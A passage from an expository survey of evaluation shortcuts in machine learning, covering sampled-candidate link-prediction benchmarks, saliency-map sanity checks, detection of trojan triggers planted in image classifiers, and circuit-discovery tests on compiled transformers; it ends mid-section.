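Ranking every entity can be slow, so some testers rank the right answer against a small random sample. This became standard in *inductive* link prediction, where the test graph contains entities absent from the training graph. An early method, GraIL, was too slow for full ranking, so its developers used 50 candidates per query, one of them correct. Most later papers copied the procedure and reported Hits@10, on which random guessing scores 20%.

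Most random candidates are the wrong type of entity. If the query asks for the genre of *Star Wars*, the alternatives may be countries, artists and professions. Suppose a graph has 3,000 entities, of which 60 are genres. Among 49 random wrong candidates, only about one will be a genre. A program that ranks genres above everything else will nearly always put the right answer in the top ten, even if it orders the genres at random. If the same program ranked all 3,000 entities, the right answer would be in the top ten only about one time in six.

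Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction*, built such a program. It infers types from the relations that an entity takes part in. For example, anything that has a capital is probably a country, so it is a plausible thing to have a currency. On the inductive versions of FB15k-237, this shortcut baseline's Hits@10 averaged 93.8%, the best of 14 methods. When it had to rank all entities, it scored 30.0%. Trained methods changed places as well:

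| Hits@10, inductive FB15k-237 | 50 random candidates | All entities |
|---|---|---|
| Type baseline | 93.8% | 30.0% |
| NodePiece (neural network) | 92.6% | 45.0% |
| AnyBURL (learns rules) | 75.3% | 58.4% |

NodePiece relies mainly on the relations directly attached to an entity, so Ott and colleagues suspect that it was mostly learning types. The type baseline came only 13th on WN18RR, because word senses do not divide into types as sharply as people and countries do. The baseline's ranking also depends on the measure used. By mean reciprocal rank, it came only seventh on FB15k-237, even with random candidates.

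A small sample inflates a method's score even when entity types play no part. If the right answer ranks 300th among 3,000 entities, about a tenth of the others are ahead of it. In a sample with 49 of those others, about five will be ahead, so the answer typically ranks around sixth and counts as a top-ten hit. *Are We Wasting Time?* (2024) derives the general result that smaller samples give more optimistic scores. A sample that is adequate for one graph may be far too small for another. *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (2021) examined a large benchmark drawn from Wikidata, with 500 wrong candidates per query, and found that only about 10% of its test entries had even one of the right type.

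Ott and colleagues recommend ranking all entities where possible. For slower methods, they published sets of 50 wrong candidates of the right type. For example, the wrong candidates for a question about which artist plays indie rock now include Katy Perry and AC/DC instead of a currency. With these candidates, NodePiece again fell behind AnyBURL.

### Answers that are close by

Ranking all entities does not remove every shortcut from inductive benchmarks. Shomer and colleagues tried *personalised PageRank*, which measures how close entities are in a graph. Imagine a walker who starts at the query entity, follows links at random, and at each step has a fixed chance α of jumping back to the start. An entity's score is the long-run share of time the walker spends there:

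score = α × Σ (1 − α)^k × (probability of being there after k steps), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, ...

Short walks count most, so nearby entities score highest. The method involves no learning and ignores the relation in the query, so it gives the same ranking for a person's employer as for their place of birth.

| Hits@10, ranking all entities | Personalised PageRank | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|
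| WN18RR, inductive version 1 | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| FB15k-237, inductive version 1 | 41.2% | 60.7% |
| ILPC-L (inductive) | 22.5% | 14.6% |
| WN18RR, original | 46.2% | 59.9% |
| FB15k-237, original | 2.7% | 66.6% |

On the inductive benchmarks, the best trained models scored on average only 25% to 29% higher than PageRank, in relative terms. PageRank almost completely failed on the original FB15k-237, probably in part because of the repair of FB15k. The query entity's direct neighbours score highly under PageRank, but after the repair they are never the withheld answer.

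Shomer and colleagues traced PageRank's success to the way researchers cut inductive benchmarks out of larger graphs. The usual procedure picks some starting entities, takes the links within two steps of them as the training graph, and builds the test graph from the links that remain. Removing links moves most pairs of entities further apart, but pairs joined by a real fact tend to have several short connections, so they stay close. Across 25 datasets, the gap between the average distances for right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.87 with PageRank's Hits@10.

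Closeness is a reasonable clue in a real graph, but the way the benchmark was built exaggerated it. Tuning the procedure did not help much, as PageRank stayed above 16% in all 17 settings that Shomer and colleagues tried on FB15k-237. They then divided graphs into clusters with many links inside and few between, and used separate clusters for training and testing. Separating the clusters barely changes the distances inside them. In the setting where relations as well as entities can be new, PageRank's average on versions of FB15k-237 fell from 21.4% to 10.8%. InGram, a model designed for that setting, had outperformed RED-GNN and NBFNet on the old versions but did worse than both on the new ones.

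The new method keeps the distances of the original graph, along with any problems they already had. On one of the two new test graphs from WN18RR, PageRank still scored 66.2%, compared with 75.5% for the best trained model. PageRank's score is presumably due partly to the symmetric relations that remain in WN18RR, because a reversed triple puts the answer one step from the query entity.

### Tied scores

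A ranking program also needs a rule for candidates with equal scores. Suppose a broken model gives all 1,000 candidates the same score. Its result depends entirely on where the program puts the right answer:

| Place of the right answer among the ties | Rank | Mean reciprocal rank | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Random | 1 to 1,000 | 0.0075 | 1% |
| Average rank | 500.5 | 0.0020 | 0% |
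| Last | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0% |

The random figure is the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, which is 7.49 / 1,000. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* says that random placement and average rank should give the same result on a large test set. That is true of the mean rank, but not of the mean reciprocal rank, which an occasional lucky first place raises a great deal. Papers therefore need to state which rule they used.

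Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found that the most generous rule for handling ties had inflated published results. They were suspicious because some new neural models made large gains on one benchmark and none on another. ConvKB, for instance, had scored 21.8% higher than ConvE on FB15k-237 but 42.3% lower on WN18RR. In ConvKB and a related model, CapsE, one processing step sets negative numbers to zero. On FB15k-237 it zeroed about 90% of the values, so many different triples got identical scores. For an average query, 125 wrong entities tied with the right answer in ConvKB and 197 in CapsE, while ties almost never happened in ConvE.

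The programs that scored ConvKB and CapsE put the right answer first among the ties. When the right answer was instead placed at random among the ties, CapsE's mean reciprocal rank fell from a reported 0.523 to 0.150, and ConvKB's from 0.396 to 0.243. Both scores were then below ConvE's, which stayed at about 0.324. This is a scoring error rather than a shortcut, because the ranks themselves were wrong. Testers can still easily catch it with a baseline model that always outputs the same number. If that model scores well, the scoring program has an error.

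Sun and colleagues also found that the training code of a third model, KBAT, had used test triples. Fixing this leak lowered its score from 0.518 to 0.157. *Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?* later raised the score to 0.350 by training the model differently. It then replaced the component that gathers information from neighbouring entities with a plain network that ignores them, and got comparable results. So even a score obtained without leakage may not show that the component a model's designers emphasise is responsible for its performance.

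### True facts that count as errors

Gaps in the answer key can make methods look worse than they are, whereas the problems so far mostly make them look better. If a graph does not record that Sarah lives in Germany, the statement is false under what Ali and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, but unknown under the open-world assumption. Knowledge graphs are far too incomplete for the closed-world assumption. In Freebase, over 70% of people had no recorded place of birth. Yet a ranking test treats every unrecorded answer as wrong.

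Moon and colleagues give the example of a query for places in Quebec, where the withheld answer is the town of Rosemère. One model ranked it 146th. Filtering out the 137 other places listed in the graph as being in Quebec moved it up to 9th. Seven of the eight entities still ahead of it were also in Quebec, but those facts were missing from the graph. Filtering out those seven as well would have moved Rosemère up to 2nd and raised its reciprocal rank from 0.11 to 0.50.

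The same gaps distort false-positive rates when a model has to accept or reject links. Take 10,000 possible links that are absent from the training data. Of these, 50 are withheld facts, 150 are true but unrecorded, and 9,800 are false. Suppose a model accepts 100 of them:

| | Possible links | Accepted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld facts | 50 | 30 |
| True but unrecorded | 150 | 40 |
| False | 9,800 | 30 |

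The testers see 30 correct links and 70 errors. They calculate a false-positive rate of 70 / 9,950, or 0.70%, but the real rate is 30 / 9,800, or 0.31%. They also conclude that 70% of the accepted links are wrong, but only 30% are. The measured false-positive rate is too high whenever a model accepts true unrecorded links more readily than false ones, so the test penalises a model for the discoveries people want from it.

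Harder candidates can make this worse because they are more likely to be correct answers missing from the dataset. Another band might also play indie rock, whereas a randomly chosen currency certainly doesn't. When Ott and colleagues chose candidates of the right type, they could exclude only the triples on record. The most direct remedy is to have people check a sample of the highest-ranked "errors", though this is slow and must be repeated for each new model.

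Ranking tests don't measure false positives, because every query in them has an answer. A model that would name a spouse for every unmarried person isn't marked down for it. *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018) argues that ranking tests suit question answering but can mislead about how well a model fills gaps in a database, where most of the added facts must be correct.

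By mid-2026, these criticisms had only partly changed practice. According to Moon and colleagues, researchers still commonly report mean rank, mean reciprocal rank and Hits@k, usually with filtering, and tie-breaking has become a recognised part of the protocol. The standard scores still largely fail to account for popularity and missing facts. Moon and colleagues' alternative, PROBE, replaces 1/rank with 1/rank^α and adds the popularity weights described above, whose strength is set by β. They report that it preserves the order of models better than existing measures when facts are missing. However, different settings favour different models. A model that ranks the correct answers to three queries 1st, 2nd and 300th beats one that ranks them 2nd, 3rd and 10th at α = 1, but loses to it at α = 0.25. Testers would have to fix both settings before seeing any results so that they couldn't choose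 the ones that suit their own model.

### Facts learned in pretraining

The pretraining data of newer models may include the withheld facts. ULTRA is a model pretrained on several knowledge graphs so that it can make predictions on new ones without further training. *SEMMA* (2025) checked 54 datasets used to evaluate ULTRA and found that 30 had at least one triple from the test graph in the pretraining data. This overlap occurs because many benchmarks are samples of the same few sources, such as Freebase and WordNet. Sometimes the pretraining data contains the exact fact that answers a query, and sometimes it contains only surrounding facts, which give a weaker advantage.

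Shomer and colleagues measured how much overlap between datasets helps ULTRA by retraining it without the graph from which each new benchmark came. A count of overlapping datasets does not show this effect. Hits@10 fell by 4.7, 3.6 and 2.5 percentage points on three of the seven test graphs and changed by less than one point on the other four. The leak therefore explained only a small part of ULTRA's score.

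Language models are harder to check because they learn from text as well as from graphs. A model trained on Wikipedia can complete (Ludwig van Beethoven, place of birth, ?) without using the graph. One check is to test the model on material newer than its training data. *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (2025) did this with Llama 2, whose training data ended in September 2022, using it to assign computer science papers to subject areas. After fine-tuning, the model scored 75.5% on an older collection and 76.0% on papers from 2023, while an ordinary graph network fell from 69.9% to 65.3%. There was no sign that memory had helped the language model. But a paper's subject is usually clear from its text, whereas a model must either have learned a birthplace already or infer it from the graph.

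Scores from more recent models are also harder to trust, because the models may have memorised the test answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested language models on 20 general benchmarks and found that some could reproduce complete test questions with their reference answers. Giving no credit for those items changed the models' ranking. FB15k-237 and WN18RR have been public for years, so their test files could easily be in training data too. A suitable shortcut baseline for link prediction is to give the language model each query without the graph. Testers can also replace entity names with arbitrary codes, which keeps the graph's structure intact but makes remembered facts much harder to use. This removes legitimate clues in the names, so a lower score with codes does not by itself prove that the model had memorised the answers.

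## Image classifiers with planted triggers

In 2018, interpretability researchers found that a program with no information about an image classifier produced much the same pictures as several popular tools for explaining such classifiers. Other researchers later planted flaws in image classifiers and tested whether tools could find them.

### Explanation maps that barely depend on the network

A *saliency map* is a picture that marks which pixels mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score of the predicted category. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network. Even when the map for a photograph of a bird outlines the bird, the network may not have recognised the bird by its shape.

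Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned:

1. Make a saliency map for one image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make a new map of the same image.
3. Continue down through the network, making a map at each step, until all the weights are random.
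4. Compare each map with the original, for instance by checking whether they rank the pixels in the same order of importance.

By the end, nothing the network learned in training is left, so a map that depends on that learning should have changed completely. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same, as did those from Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM.

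In maps from methods that multiply the gradient by the image, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because the image remains visible in the product even when the gradient is noise. However, the maps no longer agreed on which pixels counted for the category and which counted against it.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

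An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither the network nor its training data, produced pictures very similar to those of the methods that failed. It therefore serves as a baseline for how plausible a picture can look without any information about the network. People can see where the bird is, so any outline of it seems a reasonable explanation.

The randomisation test remains in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended it to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new classifier design. But a saliency map can pass the test because it changes with the weights, and still mark the wrong pixels. Testers can rule this out only if they know which pixels are correct.

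### Twelve planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted the answers themselves. They used *trojans*, hidden associations that make a model give a chosen wrong answer when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. They took ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset, and trained it further on data in which they had altered or relabelled a few images. They planted four triggers of each of three kinds:

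| Kind of trigger | Example | Training images changed, per trigger | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural object in the photograph | Fork → "cicada" | about 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers work on only one category of image. A green star, for example, makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. The extra training lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

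Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency tools on an easy version of the task, using images that already contained a patch trigger. They scored each tool by the correlation between its map and the patch's true position. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat an edge detector. Five others did modestly better than the edge detector on average. None of these tools could have found an unknown trigger, because someone first has to supply an image that contains it.

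The main comparison therefore used nine tools that create or select images likely to make the network predict the target category. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. Others optimised a patch until it made the network give the wrong answer, and two of these used an image generator to make the patch look more like a real object. One tool, SNAFUE, searched 265,457 natural images for the ones whose representations in the network were most similar to those of such artificial patches.

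People then tried to identify each trigger from a tool's ten best images. They chose from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each tool had its own group of 100 people, and another group saw the output of all nine tools together. This last group did best, answering correctly 49% of the time, although its lead over the best single tool was not statistically significant. No tool succeeded with style triggers. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, did worse than the people on the same tests.

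### What the multiple-choice scores measure

A score of 49% includes lucky guesses. If a share s of people recognise the trigger and the rest choose evenly among eight options, then

s + (1 − s) / 8 = 0.49,

which gives s = 0.42. But people who see nothing useful may not choose evenly. Casper and colleagues suspected this with TABOR, one of the nine tools. Its images were essentially noise, but the noise may have looked more like the correct option than like the others.

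Results for a later tool, FEUD, support their suspicion. FEUD optimises a patch, generates a caption for it, and then redraws it with an image generator. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give its captions and recognition rates for all 12 triggers, including these:

| Trigger | Target category | What FEUD's caption describes | People who chose correctly |
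|---|---|---|---|
| Clownfish patch | Albatross | A clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Fork | Cicada | A fork on a plate | 85% |
| Jellybean style | Ruler | A dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
| Jaguar style | Vizsla (a breed of dog) | A dog on grass with a toy | 13% |
| Apple | Bucket | Hands holding a blue and green object | 3% |

If 100 people choose at random, with every option equally likely, about 95% of results should fall between 6% and 19%. The jellybean result is well above that range, although the caption has nothing to do with jellybeans. The apple result is below it. The simpler explanation is that people favour some options even when the images are useless, though the images may have held clues that the captions missed. For the jaguar, FEUD seems to have drawn the target category instead of the trigger.

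Scores also depend on the wrong options, as they do in link-prediction tests that use a small sample of candidates. Casper and colleagues chose alternatives with similar colours or meanings to make the questions moderately hard. Easier alternatives would have raised every score, and someone looking for an unknown flaw does not have a list of eight possibilities. One remedy is to show another group the same options with images made from a control model, and use that group's choices as the chance level for each question. Another is to ask people for an answer without giving them options.

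### Four secret triggers

The same network contained four more natural-object triggers that the paper did not name. They became part of a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

In the main contest, entrants tried to beat the 49% record on the 12 original triggers. They knew the triggers, so they could adjust a tool until its pictures looked right. Yun and colleagues set a new record. FEUD came second, with an average recognition rate of 45% across the 12 triggers, below the old record.

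For the secret triggers, entrants could use any method but had one guess per trigger, according to MIT CSAIL's competition page, *Challenges and Prizes*. Five entries made 15 correct guesses out of 20:

| Target category | Secret trigger | Correct entries | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 5 of 5 | – |
| Drum | Carrot | 3 of 5 | Barrel, basket |
| Coho salmon | Chair | 4 of 5 | White dog |
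| Punching bag | Potted plant | 3 of 5 | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

This is better evidence of discovery than the survey scores, despite the small number of triggers. Nobody could have reached "carrot" by eliminating seven other options, and a carrot has no obvious connection with a drum. Some of the wrong guesses may be true of the network. Boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so the network could well have learned that association from ordinary photographs, but it counts as an error because nobody planted it.

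Two entries found all four triggers. One was TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, which works with words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP to convert a word into a direction in the classifier's activations and measures how much moving in that direction would raise the target category's score. A language model supplied the words to try. Many words matter to a category for reasons unrelated to a trigger, so TextCAVs ran the same measurement on a normal ImageNet classifier and ranked words by the difference between the two results.

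Yun and colleagues also found all four. They trained an image generator to produce patches that made the network choose the target category without resembling that category. They too compared the network with a clean one, looking at which categories each tended to confuse.

Whether comparing with a clean model is a shortcut depends on the flaw. If an attacker has tampered with a copy of a public model, the original is a fair comparison. If a network has learned a flaw from ordinary training data, a clean network trained on the same data probably has it too, and the comparison would hide it. The comparison was not essential here, since FEUD and another tool, Prototype Generation, each found three of the four triggers, and their published descriptions mention no clean model.

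Entrants also knew that each trigger existed, that it was a natural object, and which category it produced, which they would not know with an unknown model. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* advised that tools which favour recognisable images should do well, because people could recognise all the triggers. A real flaw may depend on a texture or a combination of features that has no name, and tools which favour recognisable images would mislead people looking for it.

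Planted associations also tend to be unusually strong, so Casper and colleagues acknowledge that finding them may be much easier than real debugging. Even so, the tools missed some obvious cases. When the experimenters put the four patch triggers among the images SNAFUE searched, its top ten images included the right trigger for only two of the four.

### Deciding whether there is a trigger

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested whether detectors could tell if a model contained a trojan at all, which the competition did not test. Research teams received a labelled mixture of clean and trojaned models, built a detector, and submitted it to a server that ran it on hidden test models. Keeping these models hidden prevented the teams from tuning their detectors to them directly.

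A detector can do well in this test without finding a trigger. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) classified models without running them on any images. They treated each model's weights as a list of numbers, subtracted the weights of the public model from which the test models had been fine-tuned, selected the 1,000 weights that best separated clean from trojaned examples, and fitted a linear classifier.

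| TrojAI vision round | AUC of the linear classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |

Here the AUC measures how well a method separates trojaned models from clean ones. In round 13, the hidden models and their triggers differed from those in the training set, and the linear classifier did little better than chance. The only method that scored above 0.8 reconstructed triggers. The linear classifier is a legitimate detector if future trojans resemble past ones, but its high scores show that a team could do well in some rounds by learning how the organisers' planting had changed the weights.

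Some of the clean models had learned accidental associations that behaved much like trojans, such as a link between cows and grass. Reese and colleagues report that these associations often caused false alarms.

### Vision tests since 2025

Newer tests require written explanations. For *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 image recognisers with planted dependencies of 18 kinds. One recognises birds more readily on a beach. Each recogniser combines two existing models. The first scores the image for the object, and the second lowers that score if the planted condition is absent. The correct answer is therefore known precisely. But the dependency lies in how the two models are joined, so the benchmark cannot show whether a tool can find a dependency inside a trained network's weights.

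Their investigator agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generates and edits images, observes the scores, and describes the dependency in its own words. It then checks its description by generating images that should score high or low, and starts again if the results disagree. The final evaluation used nearly the same check, so the agent could revise its answer before being scored. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by running a simpler agent ten times and keeping the answer that scored best on the evaluation's measure, but the self-checking agent still did better.

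A language model also compared the agent's descriptions with those of rival methods and chose the one closer to the planted answer. In one set of comparisons, it chose the agent's description 59% to 62% of the time. As with multiple choice, it had to pick one even if both were wrong. A test on ten recognisers with two planted dependencies is easier to interpret. When a recogniser required both conditions, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either condition was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one.

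An agent can also guess from general knowledge, without running any experiments, that an apron detector favours women. Li and colleagues therefore included reversed cases, such as an apron detector that favours men. The agent's descriptions predicted these models' behaviour less well, and the researchers suggest that the language model's prior beliefs are a likely cause. None of their comparison methods gave the language model only the object's name and asked it to guess, which would have tested this shortcut directly.

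Other recent work checks tools against known flaws. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven ImageNet categories with documented false cues, such as graffiti for "freight car", and found a feature for the cue in every case. The experimenters chose images containing the cue and picked out the matching feature themselves, so the result shows that the features exist, but not that someone who didn't already know the cues would have noticed them.

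## Transformers built to contain a known circuit

The researchers who planted triggers in image classifiers knew what the networks would respond to, but not which internal parts produced the response. Testing circuit discovery requires knowing the correct parts in advance. Researchers can know them by writing the procedure first and then building a transformer that carries it out.

### Compiling a program into weights

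*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions match what transformers can do. Some instructions change the value at each position separately, as an MLP block can, and others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention head can.

Their main example computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". It takes two instructions. The first, is_x, writes 1 wherever the symbol is "x" and 0 elsewhere. The second averages is_x over the current position and all earlier ones:

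| Symbol | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph that runs from the input symbols to the final output.
2. List the values that each variable can take.
3. Translate each instruction into an MLP block or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
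4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.
6. Write out the weights.

For the running fraction, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer. The program needs only one MLP block followed by one attention head. But this type of transformer alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so the compiled model has four layers, and the first and last do nothing. The planted circuit consists of the two working parts and their connections.

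Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and no two of its variables share dimensions, whereas trained networks often pack many features into the same dimensions. A discovery method could do well on compiled models because of these differences.

### Retraining the models to look natural

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers to carry out the compiled programs. The new models have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads are spare. Gupta and colleagues matched each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each MLP block to the MLP block in that layer. Training then penalised three things:

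- **Wrong answers.** The new model must give the program's output on ordinary inputs.
- **Wrong behaviour inside the circuit.** The experimenters run both models on one input, but replace a circuit component's output with its value on a second input. The new model must still match the compiled one.
- **Any effect from outside the circuit.** They make the same kind of replacement in a component outside the circuit. The answer must stay correct for the first input.

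On the input "xacx", the running-fraction model outputs 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. If experimenters replace the output of the is_x component with its value on "aaaa", the model should output 0 at every position, even though the input still contains "x". Replacing a spare head's output should leave the original fractions unchanged.

The third penalty was new. An earlier training method used only the first two, and its models gave correct answers that components outside the intended circuit helped compute. With the third penalty, Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until the models passed both replacement tests every time on validation data. Of the 86 models in the full collection, 85 carry out compiled programs and one has a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification.

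The retrained weights look more natural. For the running-fraction program, Gupta and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each model's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained model. The divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the retrained one. However, networks with similar weight distributions can still divide up their computation differently. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, while a language model performs many.

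### How the discovery methods search

ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose effect falls below a threshold, τ. To measure the effect, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the connection's signal with its value from an input that does not call for the behaviour. They then check how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the full model. Written with D for the KL divergence, ACDC deletes a connection when

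D(full model, circuit without the connection) − D(full model, circuit so far) < τ.

All earlier deletions stay in place during each test, so the order of testing can change the result. The search is also slow because it runs the network again for every connection, and GPT-2 Small has 32,923 connections at the level of detail Conmy and colleagues used.

*Edge attribution patching*, or EAP, estimates the effect of every connection at once. ("Edge" is the term for a connection in a graph.) Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the network on a normal and an altered input, then make one backward pass to get the gradients. If M is the measure of the behaviour, the estimate for each connection is

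effect ≈ (normal signal − replacement signal) × gradient of M.

The method then discards the connections with the smallest effects. It takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there are.

The estimate is exact only if M changes linearly between the two signals. Suppose M equals the signal up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger signals. If the normal signal is 3 and the replacement is 0, the real effect is 1 − 0 = 1. But M is flat at 3, so the gradient there is 0, and EAP estimates an effect of 3 × 0 = 0 and would discard a connection that the behaviour depends on.

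EAP-IG (the "IG" stands for integrated gradients), the method from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the normal and altered cases. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 after that, so its average is 1/3. The estimate becomes 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. Researchers use only a few points, often five or ten, so some error remains.

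### Scoring edge by edge

Testers score a method on how well it separates the circuit's connections from all others. They measure the share of circuit connections that the method returns (the true-positive rate) and the share of other connections that it wrongly returns (the false-positive rate). Plotting these two rates against each other as the threshold for returning a connection changes gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is the method's score.

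A circuit is usually a small part of a network, and this makes the score look better than the circuit. In one small language model that Conmy and colleagues studied, the published circuit for completing Python documentation has 37 of 1,377 connections. Suppose a tool returns 100 connections:

| | In the circuit | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | 33 | 67 |
| Not returned | 4 | 1,273 |

The tool has found 89% of the circuit, with a false-positive rate of only 5%. If its ROC curve is drawn with straight lines through this single result, its AUC is 0.92. Yet two-thirds of the connections it returned are wrong, and they would seriously mislead a researcher who used them to explain the network. Plain accuracy is even less informative, since a tool that returned nothing would be 97% accurate. Testers can avoid this problem by also reporting precision, the share of returned connections that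 are correct, which is 33% here.

Gupta and colleagues used edge-level AUC to compare five methods on their 16 main models. ACDC did best overall, though its lead over EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Plain EAP did worst. A randomly drawn ACDC score would beat a randomly drawn EAP score 91% of the time. Syed and colleagues had instead found that EAP had a higher average AUC than ACDC on circuits that people had identified by hand.

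How the circuits were planted may explain part of this disagreement. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until they passed every replacement test. EAP depends on the gradient at a single point, so such small gradients would put it at a disadvantage that it might not have in an ordinary model.

### What gives the circuit away

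Compiled models make one way of searching look perfect. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the running-fraction program and on one that reverses a list, and compared two kinds of replacement value. They did the same for three circuits that people had found in language models:

| ACDC's edge-level AUC | Values from altered inputs | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Running fraction (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
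| Reversing a list (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Comparing years | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.869 | 0.539 |

ACDC recovered both compiled circuits exactly at any threshold above zero when it replaced component outputs with zeros. This is unsurprising, because the unused parts of a compiled model already output zeros, so the replacement changes nothing. A baseline that listed the components with non-zero weights would probably do about as well. In the language models, where unused parts do not already output zeros, using zeros gave lower scores than using altered inputs.

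Retraining removes the zeros but leaves another clue to where the circuit is. The third penalty trains components outside the circuit to have no effect on the answer, and each model has only one task. A tool can therefore find the circuit by looking for any components that affect the answer, without having to separate them from the machinery for other behaviours.

To check their training, Gupta and colleagues replaced one component's output at a time and recorded how often the model's answer changed. In 15 of the 16 main models, every circuit component had a larger effect than every component outside the circuit, so ranking components by this effect would give a perfect component-level AUC for those models. The exception was the model for a program that copies its input, where one component of the planted circuit had no effect.

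The same separation does not appear in GPT-2 Small. For indirect object identification, components in the published circuit had an average effect of 0.028, compared with 0.009 for other components, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. The published circuit may be incomplete, but the contrast with InterpBench still suggests that a method could succeed there using a test that would be much less reliable on a natural model.

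An even simpler baseline might work, which is to rank components by how much their outputs vary, without measuring the behaviour, because the third penalty pushes components outside the circuit towards giving the same output on every input in the task. Gupta and colleagues did not compare ACDC with this baseline or with one-at-a-time replacement, so their results do not show how much ACDC improves on either.

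When Gupta and colleagues replaced component outputs with zeros (zero ablation), the simple ranking failed to separate components inside the circuit from those outside it in four of the 16 models. In one of these, which compares the numbers of opening and closing symbols, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the answer 75% of the time. A component can pass the training test by always giving the same output, and the model may come to rely on that constant. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their planted circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", although researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable.

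One-at-a-time replacement also did badly at identifying the connections in a planted circuit. For *MIB*, a benchmark for several kinds of interpretability method, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a planted circuit for indirect object identification. Measuring each connection's exact effect gave an AUC of 0.28, below the 0.44 of their random baseline. EAP, which only approximates those effects, scored between 0.73 and 0.78.

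It is odd that EAP does so much better than exact patching, which it approximates. Mueller and colleagues note that they used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and that the effects of separate replacements may not predict the effect of many at once. The second explanation applies equally to EAP, so it cannot by itself account for the difference. The result comes from a single planted model, so it is weak evidence about the method in general, but it does show that planted connections are not always easy to separate when planted components are.

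### Faithfulness can choose the worse circuit

Researchers can also use planted circuits to test faithfulness. Geng and colleagues compared faithfulness with behaviour on fresh prompts, using ten InterpBench models and four tasks with published circuits in language models. For each task, they ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP (a method that learns which connections to keep) 30 times each. They cut every resulting circuit to the size of the known one, so that none could score higher simply by being larger.

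Writing F for a circuit's faithfulness and Q for its behavioural score, each measured on a separate set of 100 prompts, Geng and colleagues call a pair of circuits *misranked* if

Q(better) > Q(worse) but F(better) < F(worse).

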